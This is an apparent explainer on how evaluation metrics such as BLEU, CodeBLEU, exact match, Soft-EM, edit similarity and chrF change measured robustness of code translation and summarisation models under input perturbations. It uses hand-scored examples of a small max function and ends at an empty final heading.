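# How the choice of metric changes robustness results for code models: BLEU, CodeBLEU, exact match and Soft-EM

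## How the robustness of a code model is tested

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code as input and produces output such as a translation into another programming language or a description in English. Its robustness is how well it maintains the quality of that output when the input changes. This matters because programmers choose odd names, leave functions half finished and copy fragments out of context, and attackers may alter code on purpose to make a model fail. Researchers usually test robustness by altering the input, running the model again and recording how far a score of its output falls. The choice of score affects the size of the fall and sometimes determines whether the score falls or rises.

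### Tasks and references

Three tasks recur in these experiments. In code translation, the model turns a function into an equivalent one in another language. In code repair, it corrects a function that has a bug. In code summarisation, it describes in a sentence or so what a function does. For each test item, the evaluator compares the model's output, called the candidate, with a known good answer, called the reference.

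*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides benchmarks for all three tasks, and later robustness studies reuse them. The references come from code and documentation that programmers had already written for other purposes. In summarisation, the reference is the first paragraph of the function's documentation. In repair, it is the same Java function after a commit whose message mentions fixing a bug.

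Lu and colleagues took the translation references from four open-source projects that began in Java and that developers later ported to C#. They paired methods with the same signature (the line that gives a method's name and parameters) in classes with the same or similar names. They then discarded pairs that had too few tokens (single names, keywords or symbols) in common. That left 11,800 pairs, of which 1,000 serve as the test set. In one pair they print, `super(args)` in Java becomes `base(args)` in C#, and `IllegalArgumentException` becomes `System.ArgumentException`, while much of the remaining text is unchanged.

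This procedure does not run the two versions to confirm that they behave alike. The pairs also have no executable tests, according to the benchmark catalogue in *SoK* (2025), a survey of security research on code models by Wu, Li and colleagues. Each reference is one developer's port, and other ports could be just as good.

A much shorter pair, made up for illustration, will serve as the example from here on. The Java input returns the larger of two integers:

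```java
int max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }
```

The expression `a > b ? a : b` means "if a is greater than b, take a, otherwise take b". The C# reference differs only in the capital letter that C# programmers give to method names:

```csharp
int Max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }
```

### Comparing text and running code

Some scores compare the candidate's text with the reference. Exact match counts the candidates that are identical to their references. BLEU, a metric borrowed from human-language translation, measures how many short token sequences the two texts share. CodeBLEU adds comparisons of program structure. Lu and colleagues report all three for code translation and repair, with CodeBLEU as the main score for translation and exact match for repair. For summarisation, they use a version of BLEU suited to short texts.

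Other scores require running the candidate code. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes computational accuracy, which measures whether the candidate function gives the same outputs as the reference for the same inputs. Pass@k, a related measure, relies on test suites.

These approaches can disagree about which of two candidates for the example is better. The first candidate, `return b < a ? a : b;`, differs from the reference in several tokens but is correct for every pair of integers. The second, `return a < b ? a : b;`, differs in a single symbol and returns the smaller number. The second is textually closer to the reference, but only the first would pass any reasonable set of tests.

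Researchers compare texts partly because running code is harder to arrange. Ren and colleagues object that it requires a separate setup for each programming language, with its own compiler and computing resources. Function-level data is also hard to run, since a method cut out of a large project often needs the rest of the project. English summaries cannot be run at all, so summarisation must be tested by comparing words or asking people.

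### The test procedure

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the unaltered test inputs and score its outputs. This gives the clean score.
2. Apply a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input code, to every test item.
3. Run the same model on the perturbed inputs and score the new outputs. This gives the attacked score.
4. Compare the two scores.

Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, write the comparison as a formula. Let F be the model, x the original input, x′ the perturbed input, y the reference and Q the score. Then

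absolute drop = Q(F(x), y) − Q(F(x′), y)

The same y appears in both terms. The input has changed and the answer that the evaluator expects has not.

Wu and colleagues instead report the relative drop, which is the absolute drop divided by the clean score. Suppose a model scores 80 on clean inputs and 60 on perturbed ones. Its absolute drop is 20 points and its relative drop is 20/80, or 25%. A second model falls from 50 to 35, an absolute drop of 15 points and a relative drop of 30%. The second model is more robust by absolute drop but less robust by relative drop. Someone choosing a model for damaged code might ignore both figures and take the first, because it scores 60 on perturbed inputs while the second scores 35.

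Experimenters choose perturbations in different ways. Jha and Reddy search for damaging ones. Their method hides each input token in turn to find which ones most influence the output, then tries substitutes for those tokens until the score Q has fallen by a set amount, subject to limits on how much of the code may change. Q is therefore used both to decide when an attack has succeeded and to measure the damage. With a different score, the search could stop at different inputs.

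The structural attacks introduced in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) involve no such search. Each one applies a fixed or random operation once, without using the model's response. The results are therefore closer to the damage from a typical alteration of that kind than to the worst an adversary could achieve. Chen and colleagues used the attacks on four fine-tuned models, which here means fairly small pre-trained code models, such as CodeT5 and PLBART, trained further on the task's own dataset. Wu and colleagues later reused the same perturbed data on six large language models. Understanding how these attacks are constructed requires knowing how a parser represents a program.

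### Syntax trees and data flow

A parser is a tool that breaks a program into its grammatical parts. The result is a syntax tree (AST, for abstract syntax tree), which shows how statements and expressions nest inside one another. Chen and colleagues used a parser called Tree-sitter. Under its Java grammar, a copy of which Code Maven hosts, the `max` method has this tree, with deeper levels further to the right:

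```
method_declaration
    integral_type
        int
    max
    formal_parameters
        (
        formal_parameter
            integral_type
                int
            a
        ,
        formal_parameter
            integral_type
                int
            b
        )
    block
        {
        return_statement
            return
            ternary_expression
                binary_expression
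                    a
                    >
                    b
                ?
                a
                :
                b
            ;
        }
```

The leaves, which have nothing beneath them, are the method's 20 tokens. Reading them from top to bottom gives the original text. The 11 inner nodes, such as `block` and `return_statement`, don't appear in the text, but they group the tokens that belong together.

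Data flow is a second way to represent a program. In *GraphCodeBERT*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) define it as a graph in which each node is an occurrence of a variable and each arrow shows where a value comes from. To build it, they parse the code into a tree, take the variables from the leaves and add the arrows. An assignment such as `v = max_value - min_value` produces two arrows into `v`, one from each variable on the right. The `max` method has four arrows, because the parameters `a` and `b` each supply the value for two later occurrences of the same variable.

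The two representations reveal different mistakes. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that computes a mean and should end in `return y`. A candidate that ends in `return x` has a tree of the same shape, but its data flow differs because the returned value comes from a different variable. Neither representation fully captures what a program does, though. Changing `>` to `<` in the `max` method makes it return the smaller number but leaves the shape of the tree and the four data-flow arrows the same.

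### Four structural attacks

The subtree attack deletes part of the program. Chen and colleagues parse the code, list the nodes that have a leaf directly beneath them, pick one at random, remove everything under it and turn the remaining tree back into text. If the draw falls on `return_statement`, the example becomes:

```java
int max(int a, int b) { }
```

This matches the case Chen and colleagues illustrate, in which a Python version of the same function loses its `return` line. The severity depends heavily on which node is drawn, and all 11 inner nodes of the example are eligible under the published algorithm. Removing the contents of `binary_expression` leaves `return ? a : b;`, which lacks only the comparison, while removing the contents of the top node leaves nothing.

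The signature attack changes less than its name suggests. It replaces the function's name with another word, chosen at random from a vocabulary, and leaves the parameters and the body alone:

```java
int sum(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }
```

The method still returns the larger number. As long as no other code calls it by its old name, the change is semantics-preserving, meaning that the program behaves as it did before. However, the name now gives readers a false hint about what the method does.

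The remaining two attacks keep every token and rebuild the sequence by walking through the tree and writing down each leaf on arrival. Breadth-first search (BFS) goes level by level: first the nodes directly under the top one, then the nodes beneath those, and so on. For the example it gives:

```
max } { ) , ( int ; return b a b : a ? int int b > a
```

The name `max` comes first because it is the only leaf directly under the top node, and the comparison comes last because it is deepest. Tokens that belonged together are now separated, and the types of the two parameters are several places away from the parameters.

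Depth-first search (DFS) follows each branch to the bottom before it turns to the next:

```
} ; b : a ? b > a return { ) b int , a int ( max int
```

This is the original method backwards, token by token, because the two sequences above follow the samples in Chen and colleagues' paper, which come from walks that take the branches from right to left. Taken literally, the paper's pseudocode goes from left to right, but a left-to-right DFS would return the tokens in their original order and so would not be an attack. Chen and colleagues also describe DFS sequences as closer to the order in which code executes, which fits the pseudocode better than the samples. Anyone who rebuilds the attack from the paper should check the direction first.

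### What should the model output now?

When a perturbation preserves behaviour and leaves the names alone, the old reference is still correct. For example, if someone rewrites `a > b` as `b < a` in the Java input, the old C# reference is still a correct translation. Whether the old reference still applies is less clear for the four structural attacks, and keeping it requires something different of the model for each one.

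If a method is renamed `sum`, a faithful translation is a C# method called `Sum`, with the body unchanged. The old reference still has `Max`. To match it, the model would have to change the name to suit the body without being asked, which many users would call an error in a translator. One condition in Jha and Reddy's goal for an attack is that the output must change, F(x′) ≠ F(x), and a model that translates faithfully always meets this condition when a method is renamed.

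In summarisation, by contrast, the old summary, "Returns the maximum of two integers", is still true after the same renaming. A model that writes "Sum of two terms", as in the illustration by Chen and colleagues, has been misled by the name. The unchanged reference is therefore the right standard, at least when the body contains enough information to recover the method's purpose. But in another of their cases, the attack renames a Python function from `dailymotion_download` to `sum`, and the word "dailymotion" appears nowhere else in the code, so a model could mention the website only by guessing.

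Deletion raises a harder problem because the input may no longer be a complete program. A Java compiler would reject `int max(int a, int b) { }` because the method is declared to return an integer but has no `return` statement. A literal translation would be an equally empty C# method, but to match the old reference the model must restore the missing line, which tests completion as much as translation. Here the model can infer the line from the method's name, but in a long method with an unusual purpose there may be no way to infer what was deleted. Chen and colleagues present this attack among changes that are imperceptible to humans, a description that hardly fits a missing `return` statement.

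After a traversal, the text is generally no longer a valid program. Chen and colleagues argue that it contains equivalent information, so a robust model should be able to extract what it needs. The reversed DFS text does contain equivalent information, because reading it backwards restores the method exactly. The argument is weaker for BFS, and they concede that the sequence may lose some of the code's meaning when a condition is separated from the statements that depend on it. Even where the information survives, the model has to recognize that the input is a scrambled method and put it back in order before translating it, a skill that a fine-tuned translation model's ordinary training data does not require.

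An evaluator can keep the old answer, called a fixed reference, or change it to match the perturbed input, called an adapted reference. Adapting the reference is easy for the renamed method, where `Sum` replaces `Max`. For the deletion, the evaluator removes the corresponding C# line, which is feasible when the two versions correspond line by line and awkward when they do not. The traversed text has no obvious adapted reference, because a string of tokens that is not a program has no correct translation.

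## How BLEU and CodeBLEU score code

When the reference stays fixed, the size of a drop in score depends on how the metric penalizes differences between two programs. The C# reference from the running example, `int Max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }`, has 20 tokens, which is short enough to score candidates against by hand.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It is built on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The reference has 20 single tokens, 19 pairs, 18 triples and 17 runs of four. For each n from 1 to 4, the evaluator computes a precision:

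pₙ = (candidate n-grams that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams in the candidate)

BLEU counts an n-gram as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), the BLEU module of a Python toolkit for language processing, illustrates the rule with a candidate that consists of the word "the" seven times. The best-matching reference contains "the" twice, so p₁ is 2/7 rather than the 7/7 it would be without clipping.

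BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Because BLEU multiplies the precisions, a zero in any of them makes the score zero. If a candidate contains the reference's 20 tokens in reverse order, p₁ is 1 but no pair of adjacent tokens matches, so BLEU is 0.

BLEU includes a brevity penalty (BP) because precision alone would favour very short candidates. If c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's, BP is 1 when c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For example, the literal translation of the method that lost its `return` line is `int Max(int a, int b) { }`, which has 11 tokens to the reference's 20. Its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 11/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, with a geometric mean of 0.915. The penalty is e^(1 − 20/11), or 0.441, so BLEU is 0.404. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100 and would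 report 40.36.

A single wrong token costs much more than its share of the text. Suppose a candidate has `<` where the reference has `>`. That is one token in 20, but four of the 17 runs of four contain it:

```
{ return a >
return a > b
a > b ?
> b ? a
```

The precisions become 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, and BLEU falls from 100 to 85.79. A wrong token near either end of the function breaks fewer runs and costs less. In general, if one token well inside an L-token function is wrong and the rest is identical, the four fractions multiply out to

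BLEU = [(L − 5)(L − 7) / (L(L − 2))]^(1/4)

For L = 100 this gives 97.44. The same mistake lowers BLEU by 14 points in a 20-token function and by less than 3 in a 100-token one, so the length of the functions in a test set affects the drop an attack appears to cause.

The order of longer blocks also has little effect on BLEU. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran et al., 2019) gives the reference `A B C D` and the candidates `A B E C D` and `C D E A B`, which have the same BLEU score because both contain the pairs `A B` and `C D`. If `A B` opens a file, `E` reads it and `C D` closes it, the second candidate closes the file before opening it. The paper also includes a real output from lpSMT, an older model that translates phrase by phrase. When translating a Java call to `super` into C#'s `base`, lpSMT split the call between the method's header and its body. The result does not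 compile, but its BLEU score is 0.673.

### Tokens, smoothing and averaging

Two evaluators can apply this formula to the same outputs and report different numbers, because it leaves several choices open.

The score depends partly on what counts as a token. The main CodeBLEU script, Microsoft's *calc code bleu*, splits code at spaces, so unless the evaluator first puts spaces around the punctuation, `Max(int` and `b;` are each a single token. For example, a correct candidate that names its parameters `x` and `y` has a BLEU score of 22.42 against the reference when the punctuation is separated. With ordinary spacing, the reference has 15 tokens, no three-token sequence matches, and the same script gives 4.84.

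That second figure is above zero only because the script smooths the score, meaning that it replaces zero counts with something small. The choice of smoothing matters most for short functions. A faithful translation of the renamed method might also use its own variable names:

```csharp
int Sum(int x, int y) { return x > y ? x : y; }
```

Its precisions are 13/20, 5/19, 1/18 and 0/17 for n-grams of one to four tokens. Without smoothing, BLEU is 0. PyTorch's implementation also returns 0 whenever one n-gram length has no match. The toolkit module by Lee and colleagues also leaves smoothing off by default. Microsoft copied that module into CodeBLEU and turned smoothing on. The copy adds 0.1 to any match count of zero, which raises the score to 8.65 out of 100.

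*remove duplicates* (Wang, 2021), a change to the CodeT5 model's repository, lists this copy and two other BLEU scripts. One of the other two adds 1 to the top and bottom of all four fractions, which gives a score of 18.49. The other converts everything to lower case by default, so `max` would match `Max`, although C# treats them as different names. If a paper reports "BLEU" without naming the script, readers can't tell which of these calculations it used.

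BLEU scores also depend on how results are combined across a test set. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and the totals over the whole set before dividing, while sentence-level BLEU scores each item separately and averages the results. For a pair of example sentences, Lee and colleagues get 0.5920 at corpus level and 0.6223 from the average. Corpus-level scoring gives long functions more influence. It also applies the brevity penalty to total length, so an overlong output can cancel the penalty for a truncated one. Smoothing has little effect on corpus-level scores because a test set of 1,000 functions will nearly always contain a matching run of four tokens, but it matters a great deal when an attack uses the score of one output at a time, as Jha and Reddy's search does.

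Published descriptions of these calculations are not always reliable. Tran and colleagues describe the brevity penalty as the ratio of the two lengths, which would raise the empty method's score from 40.36 to 50.31. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, a review by Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), defines n-grams as a set, so repeated tokens would count only once. The script that computes a reported score may follow neither description.

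### The four parts of CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU because BLEU treats all tokens alike and sees code as a flat sequence. It is a weighted sum:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

The CodeBLEU paper gives each of the four components a weight of 0.25 in its main experiments, which is also the default in Microsoft's script. For general use, it recommends 0.1 for each of the two n-gram components and 0.4 each for the syntax tree and data flow. Of the seven settings compared, this one agreed best with programmers' ratings across all three tasks. The weights limit how far renaming can lower the score. A candidate with the same tree and data flow as the reference receives at least 50 points under equal weights and 80 under the recommended ones, whatever names it uses.

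**Keyword-weighted match.** BLEU_weight is the clipped precision of single tokens, except that a keyword of the language counts five times as much as any other token:

BLEU_weight = BP × (weight of matched tokens) / (weight of all candidate tokens)

The reference has four keywords, `int` three times and `return` once, with a combined weight of 20. The other 16 tokens weigh 1 each, which brings the total to 36.

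**Subtree match.** Match_ast compares syntax trees. A subtree here is an inner node together with everything below it, and the score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate:

Match_ast = (matched subtrees) / (subtrees in the reference)

Ren and colleagues remove the leaves first so that names do not count. Because subtrees nest, a difference deep in the tree prevents every larger subtree containing it from matching. In the Java tree printed earlier, which has 11 inner nodes, replacing the comparison `a > b` with the variable `a` leaves five subtrees without a match: the comparison, the conditional expression, the `return` statement, the block and the method.

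**Data-flow match.** Match_df is the same kind of fraction for data flow:

Match_df = (matched data-flow items) / (data-flow items in the reference)

The `Max` method has six items, one for each of the four data-flow arrows described earlier and one for each of the two parameters, whose values come from outside the method. Before comparing, the procedure renames the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on in order of appearance, and it discards their positions. Consistent renaming therefore doesn't lower the score, but discarding positions hides some errors.

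### Three translations scored by hand

The following candidates all resemble the reference, but only two of them behave correctly:

```csharp
// Renamed function
int Sum(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }

// Other variable names
int Max(int x, int y) { return x > y ? x : y; }

// Wrong variable
int Max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : a; }
```

The renamed function is what a faithful model produces after the signature attack. The version with other variable names is a correct translation of the original method. The last candidate always returns `a`, even when `b` is larger. Scored with the formulas above and with punctuation as separate tokens, they come out as follows:

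| Candidate | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | Subtree | Data flow | CodeBLEU, equal weights | CodeBLEU, recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed function | 90.36 | 97.22 | 100 | 100 | 96.90 | 98.76 |
| Other variable names | 22.42 | 83.33 | 100 | 100 | 76.44 | 90.58 |
| Wrong variable | 87.39 | 97.22 | 100 | 83.33 | 91.99 | 91.79 |

For the renamed function, only the two token scores change. `Sum` is the second token, so only two n-grams of each length above one fail to match, and the precisions for lengths one to four are 19/20, 17/19, 16/18 and 15/17. The model has made no mistake, but a robustness test with a fixed reference would record a drop of almost 10 points in BLEU and about 3 in CodeBLEU. With an adapted reference, every part would stay at 100.

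Renaming the variables changes six tokens spread across the method. Only one four-token sequence still matches, `int Max ( int`, and the precisions for sequences of one to four tokens are 14/20, 7/19, 3/18 and 1/17. The syntax tree and the normalised data flow are unaffected. A longer function would usually have stretches of code without either variable, so its precisions would fall less.

The candidate with the wrong variable contains `a` four times and the reference only three, so clipping excludes one `a` from the matches. The tree match stays at 100 because one name has replaced another in the same position. Only the data-flow part of the structural score drops, with five of six items matched, because the reference has two later uses of `b` and the candidate has one.

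BLEU scores the incorrect near-copy 65 points higher than the correct version with different names. CodeBLEU narrows that gap to about 16 points with equal weights and just over 1 point with the recommended weights, but it still ranks the incorrect program higher in both cases.

Ren and colleagues give similar examples. The mean function from section 1 that returns `x` instead of `y` still has a BLEU score of 95.47 and a tree match of 100.

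Another of the paper's examples differs from its reference only in the name of a local variable, but the paper reports two sets of scores for it. The text gives a BLEU score of 75.71 and a CodeBLEU score of 88.04, while the figure caption gives 68.14 and 83.97. The text's figures are internally consistent, since the CodeBLEU components it lists (75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100) average 88.04. CodeBLEU is higher than BLEU in both versions, by about 12 points in the text and 16 in the caption.

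CodeBLEU's structural parts can also change how real models rank. In *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, Naik (2024) scored ten language models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks. Magicoder scored higher than CodeGemma on BLEU (0.251 to 0.213) but lower on CodeBLEU (0.248 to 0.287).

### What CodeBLEU still misses

Correct code can have a different shape. This candidate behaves exactly like the reference:

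```csharp
int Max(int a, int b) { if (a > b) return a; return b; }
```

Its data flow matches completely, but its BLEU score is 53.68 and its keyword-weighted score is 72.34. Only seven of the 11 subtrees in the Java tree match. Its CodeBLEU score is 72.41 with equal weights and 78.06 with the recommended weights, well below the scores of the candidate that always returns `a`. Tran and colleagues saw other harmless variations in correct translations from Java to C#, such as writing `this` before a field, adding a namespace to a type, or calling a getter instead of reading the field directly. These variations change the tokens and often the tree.

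Some serious errors, by contrast, change neither of the structural scores. The operators `>` and `<` are leaves, so the subtree match ignores them. Section 1 compared the correct body `return b < a ? a : b;` with the incorrect `return a < b ? a : b;`. Both have the same tree as the reference and the same set of data-flow items. Only their token scores differ, and these favour the incorrect body. Its BLEU score is 85.79, against 76.94 for the correct body, and its CodeBLEU score under equal weights is 95.75, against 93.54.

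The data-flow match can be perfect even when the code returns the wrong variable. The body `return a > b ? b : a;` returns the smaller number, but it uses each variable as often as the reference does. Because the comparison discards positions, all six items match, and the equal-weight CodeBLEU score is 94.91.

A test case in k4black's commonly used, unofficial CodeBLEU package for Python shows the same weakness. It compares a function that returns `a + b` with a reference that returns `second + first`. The subtree and data-flow matches are both 1.0, BLEU is 0.1041 and the total CodeBLEU score is 0.5537. These scores are reasonable for addition, where order makes no difference. If both functions subtracted instead, every count would stay the same and CodeBLEU would still be 0.5537, although the two functions would return numbers with opposite signs.

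### How the scripts handle broken code

A model under attack may produce incomplete or malformed code, and the formulas do not define how to score the structure of such code. The implementation determines this, and it differs from the paper in a few places even for valid code.

One of them is the keyword-weighted match, which Ren and colleagues write uses single tokens only. The code that Wang lists uses runs of one to four tokens and applies the keyword weights only to single tokens. It also divides by the reference's n-grams instead of the candidate's, so it measures recall (how much of the reference the candidate covers). The paper's figure of 76.46 for the variable-renaming example, barely above BLEU, fits the code better than the paper's description. In the worked examples, the code's version gives 90.88, 23.42 and 87.90, and the equal-weight CodeBLEU scores become 95.31, 61.46 and 89.66.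 The correct candidate with different variable names loses 15 points, and the other two lose less than 3.

This version also penalises truncated output twice, because missing tokens lower recall and the code then applies the brevity penalty as well. The empty method `int Max(int a, int b) { }` has a keyword-weighted score of 44.12 by the paper's formula and 21.40 by the code. For an attack that deletes part of the input, the choice between the formula and the code could noticeably change the measured drop.

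CodeBLEU gives partial credit for the syntax tree of code that does not parse. Its parser, Tree-sitter, returns a tree even for faulty input and marks the parts it could not interpret, but Microsoft's subtree-matching code does not check for errors. Intact pieces still match, while the larger subtrees around the fault usually do not. In one worked example by Ren and colleagues, the candidate does not parse because it lacks its closing brace. It also uses an undeclared variable and has two wrong types. It still matches 13 of 21 subtrees and two of three data-flow items, and its CodeBLEU score is 69.73.

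The tree score can be inflated further because the code lets one candidate subtree match several reference subtrees, while the paper's formula allows each candidate subtree to match only once. The code checks only whether each reference subtree appears somewhere in the candidate, so if a model drops one of two `int` parameters, the remaining one counts as a match for both. The data-flow code avoids this by removing each item once it has matched.

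Data-flow matching can fail more severely. If extraction raises an error, Microsoft's code catches it and continues with an empty list. If the candidate's list is empty, it matches nothing, but all of the reference's items still count in the denominator. If the reference's list is empty, that reference is left out of the calculation and the candidate loses nothing. A list can also be empty without an error, because the code keeps only variables that pass on or receive a value. The empty `Max` method never uses its parameters, so its data-flow match is 0.

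Some references have no data flow, such as a method that only returns a constant. In a corpus-level score, they add nothing to the numerator or denominator of the data-flow match. If no reference in the test set has any data flow, the code returns a data-flow score of 0 and prints a warning that suggests ignoring it, but the script still includes the 0 in the weighted sum. When items are scored one at a time, a perfect copy of such a method can therefore score only 75 points with equal weights, or 60 with the recommended ones.

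Comments can cause a larger and less obvious loss. Microsoft's main script reads one function per line, and its code for the tree and data-flow comparisons deletes everything from `//` to the end of the line before parsing. If an evaluator puts a multi-line answer on one line to fit this format, a `//` comment removes the rest of the function from both comparisons. BLEU, which the script computes separately, still includes the whole text. The script applies the same deletion to every language, so in Python, where `//` means integer division, `return a // b` becomes `return a`.

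Tran and colleagues propose RUBY as a replacement for BLEU. As Ghosh Paul and colleagues describe it, RUBY compares graphs of the dependencies within each program where it can build them. If it cannot, it compares syntax trees, and if those are unavailable too, it measures the edit distance between the token sequences. A broken candidate thus gets a score from a simpler comparison instead of a zero for the missing part. This is a drawback for robustness testing because an attack may change which comparison RUBY uses, and the clean and attacked scores would then measure different things.

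## Exact match, Soft-EM and edit similarity

The simplest alternatives to BLEU and CodeBLEU treat a program as a string of characters. They need no parser, so they can score code that doesn't parse. They differ in how much credit they give an output that nearly matches the reference, which affects how much an attack appears to lower the score.

### Exact match

Exact match is the share of candidates identical to their references. It is stricter than BLEU because every character has to match (*Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, 2025). *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), which describes a tool for completing lines of code, criticizes exact match for giving no credit to partial matches, some of which are valid completions.

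Exact match gives 0 to all three translations scored by hand in the previous section, so it cannot distinguish the correct version with different variable names from the one that always returns `a`. If the reference stays fixed under the signature attack, the exact match score of a model that translated every method perfectly, including the new name, would fall from 100 to 0. On the `max` method, the same behaviour lowers BLEU by less than 10 points.

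Length matters too. Suppose each character is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A candidate of L characters then matches its reference with probability

P(exact match) = (1 − e)^L

If an attack doubles the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, the share of correct characters falls only from 99.5% to 99%. The effect on exact match is much larger:

| Length in characters | Exact match at e = 0.5% | Exact match at e = 1% | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
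|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86.0% | 74.0% | 12.1 points | 14% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 13.4% | 23.3 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.004% | 0.7 points | 99% |

Outputs in the first row are about as long as the longest suggestions in *IntelliCode Compose*, and those in the second are closer to the length of a short function. The relative drop keeps growing with length, but the absolute drop grows and then falls almost to zero, because long outputs almost never match even before the attack. By contrast, a single wrong token lowers BLEU less in a longer function.

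Real errors are not independent. A model that picks the wrong variable name tends to repeat it, and a missing line removes dozens of characters at once. At a given error rate, this clustering leaves more outputs with no errors. If errors came in runs of five characters, exact match on 200-character functions would be about 82% and 67% at the same two error rates. Exact match would magnify the difference less, but its 18% relative drop would still be far larger than the half-point change in correct characters.

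### Two readings of Soft-EM

Wu and colleagues added Soft-EM to their translation experiments to better evaluate the output of large language models. They describe it in one footnote as character-by-character matching that produces continuous scores from 0 to 1. The footnote gives no formula, and its description fits at least two quite different calculations.

A positional score compares the characters at the same position in each text. An aligned score first lines the two texts up, allowing gaps, so that as many characters as possible match. The C# reference `int Max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }` has 47 characters, including spaces. The candidate with the renamed function differs from it in three characters, the one with other variable names in six, and the one with the wrong variable in one. All three candidates are as long as the reference, so both methods give 44/47, 41/47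 and 46/47, or 93.6, 87.2 and 97.9 out of 100.

The readings give different scores as soon as the length changes. If a candidate has one extra space before the first parenthesis, as in `int Max (int a, int b)`, every later character moves one place to the right. Only the first seven characters still match by position, so the score is 7/48, or 14.6. An aligned score would be 47/48, or 97.9. The positional score is 0 if the extra space is at the very beginning and 95.8 if it is just before the closing brace.

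This could especially distort the signature attack, because it changes a name near the start of the function. A faithful translation called `Sum` has a positional score and an aligned score of 93.6. If the attack had picked a longer word and the translation were called `Total`, the positional score would be 22.4 and the aligned score 91.8. The damage measured by the positional score would depend mostly on whether the new name had the same length as the old one.

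Large language models may also add a modifier that the reference lacks. Wu and colleagues' prompts forbid extra comments, example code and annotations, but do not specify header details such as modifiers. If a model writes `public` before an otherwise perfect translation, the positional score is 14.8, mostly from spaces and letters that match by chance. If it also renames the method `Sum`, the score drops only to 13.0. Wu and colleagues report a small drop in Soft-EM under the signature attack, but either reading could produce such a drop, so it does not show which one they used.

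It is also unclear which length Soft-EM divides by. The empty method `int Max(int a, int b) { }` has 25 characters, of which 24 match the reference by position. Dividing by the reference's length gives 51.1, but dividing by the candidate's gives 96.0, so an attack that deletes the method's body could appear either severe or almost harmless. Wu and colleagues link to a code repository, and anyone comparing new results with their Soft-EM figures should check the scoring script there first.

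### Edit similarity, subsequences and chrF

Edit similarity is a well-defined aligned score. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *RepoCoder* (2023) and *In Line with Context* (2026), two papers on generating code within large projects, both use the same formula, where y is the reference and ŷ the candidate:

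edit similarity = 1 − Lev(ŷ, y) / max(|ŷ|, |y|)

Lu and colleagues use edit similarity for line completion because it reflects how much work a developer would need to correct the output. That is reasonable if work means typing. The candidate with the wrong variable takes one keystroke to fix, but a developer has to notice the mistake first. The correct version with other variable names needs no fix, yet it scores 10 points lower.

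*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) prefers plain edit distance, partly because it is a metric in the mathematical sense. It therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two strings is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. In a robustness test, if an attack changes a model's output by five edits, the output's distance from any fixed reference can change by at most five. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer string removes this guarantee. For example, the normalised distance between `ab` and `ba` is 1, but each is only 1/3 from `aba`, for a total of 2/3.

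The same paper separates two kinds of error by computing the distance twice, once for the whole output and once for the prefix closest to the reference. If a model writes the correct method and then repeats it, the first distance is at least 47 and the second is 0. Edit similarity alone would be about 50 and would not show that the first half was perfect.

A longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of items that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2022), a study of metrics for generated attack code, describes ROUGE-L, which turns the LCS into precision and recall. Their balanced average, the F1 score, simplifies to

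F1 = 2 × LCS / (|ŷ| + |y|)

Edit similarity can be computed on characters or larger units. *Suggesting Code Edits in Interactive Machine Learning Notebooks Using Large Language Models* (2025) computes it on characters but computes ROUGE-L on subtokens, which are pieces of tokens, so a difference between the two scores may come partly from the different units.

Both methods are more sensitive to order than BLEU. In the example by Tran and colleagues, the candidates `A B E C D` and `C D E A B` have the same BLEU score against `A B C D`. If each letter counts as one item, their edit similarities are 0.8 and 0, and their subsequence scores are 0.89 and 0.44. This sensitivity penalises the candidate that closes a file before opening it, but it would equally penalise a harmless swap of two independent statements.

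The character n-gram F-score, or chrF, is closer to BLEU. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, describe a version that uses runs of one to six characters and ignores spaces. It averages precision P and recall R over the six lengths and combines them with extra weight on recall:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

Because it works on characters, chrF avoids the tokenisation choices that can change a BLEU score so much. These are the results for the three earlier candidates and two others, with the subsequence score computed on tokens:

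| Candidate | Exact match | Positional match | Edit similarity | Subsequence | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function renamed `Sum` | 0 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 95.0 | 83.4 |
| Function renamed `Total` | 0 | 22.4 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 82.8 |
| Other variable names | 0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 70.0 | 50.4 |
| Wrong variable | 0 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.0 | 91.7 |
| Extra space before `(` | 0 | 14.6 | 97.9 | 100 | 100 |

The version with other variable names has a chrF score more than twice its BLEU score of 22.42, because changing a one-letter name alters fewer of the short character sequences that chrF compares. This version is correct, but the wrong-variable candidate still scores higher on every metric in the table except exact match.

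### Behaviour and the importance of each character

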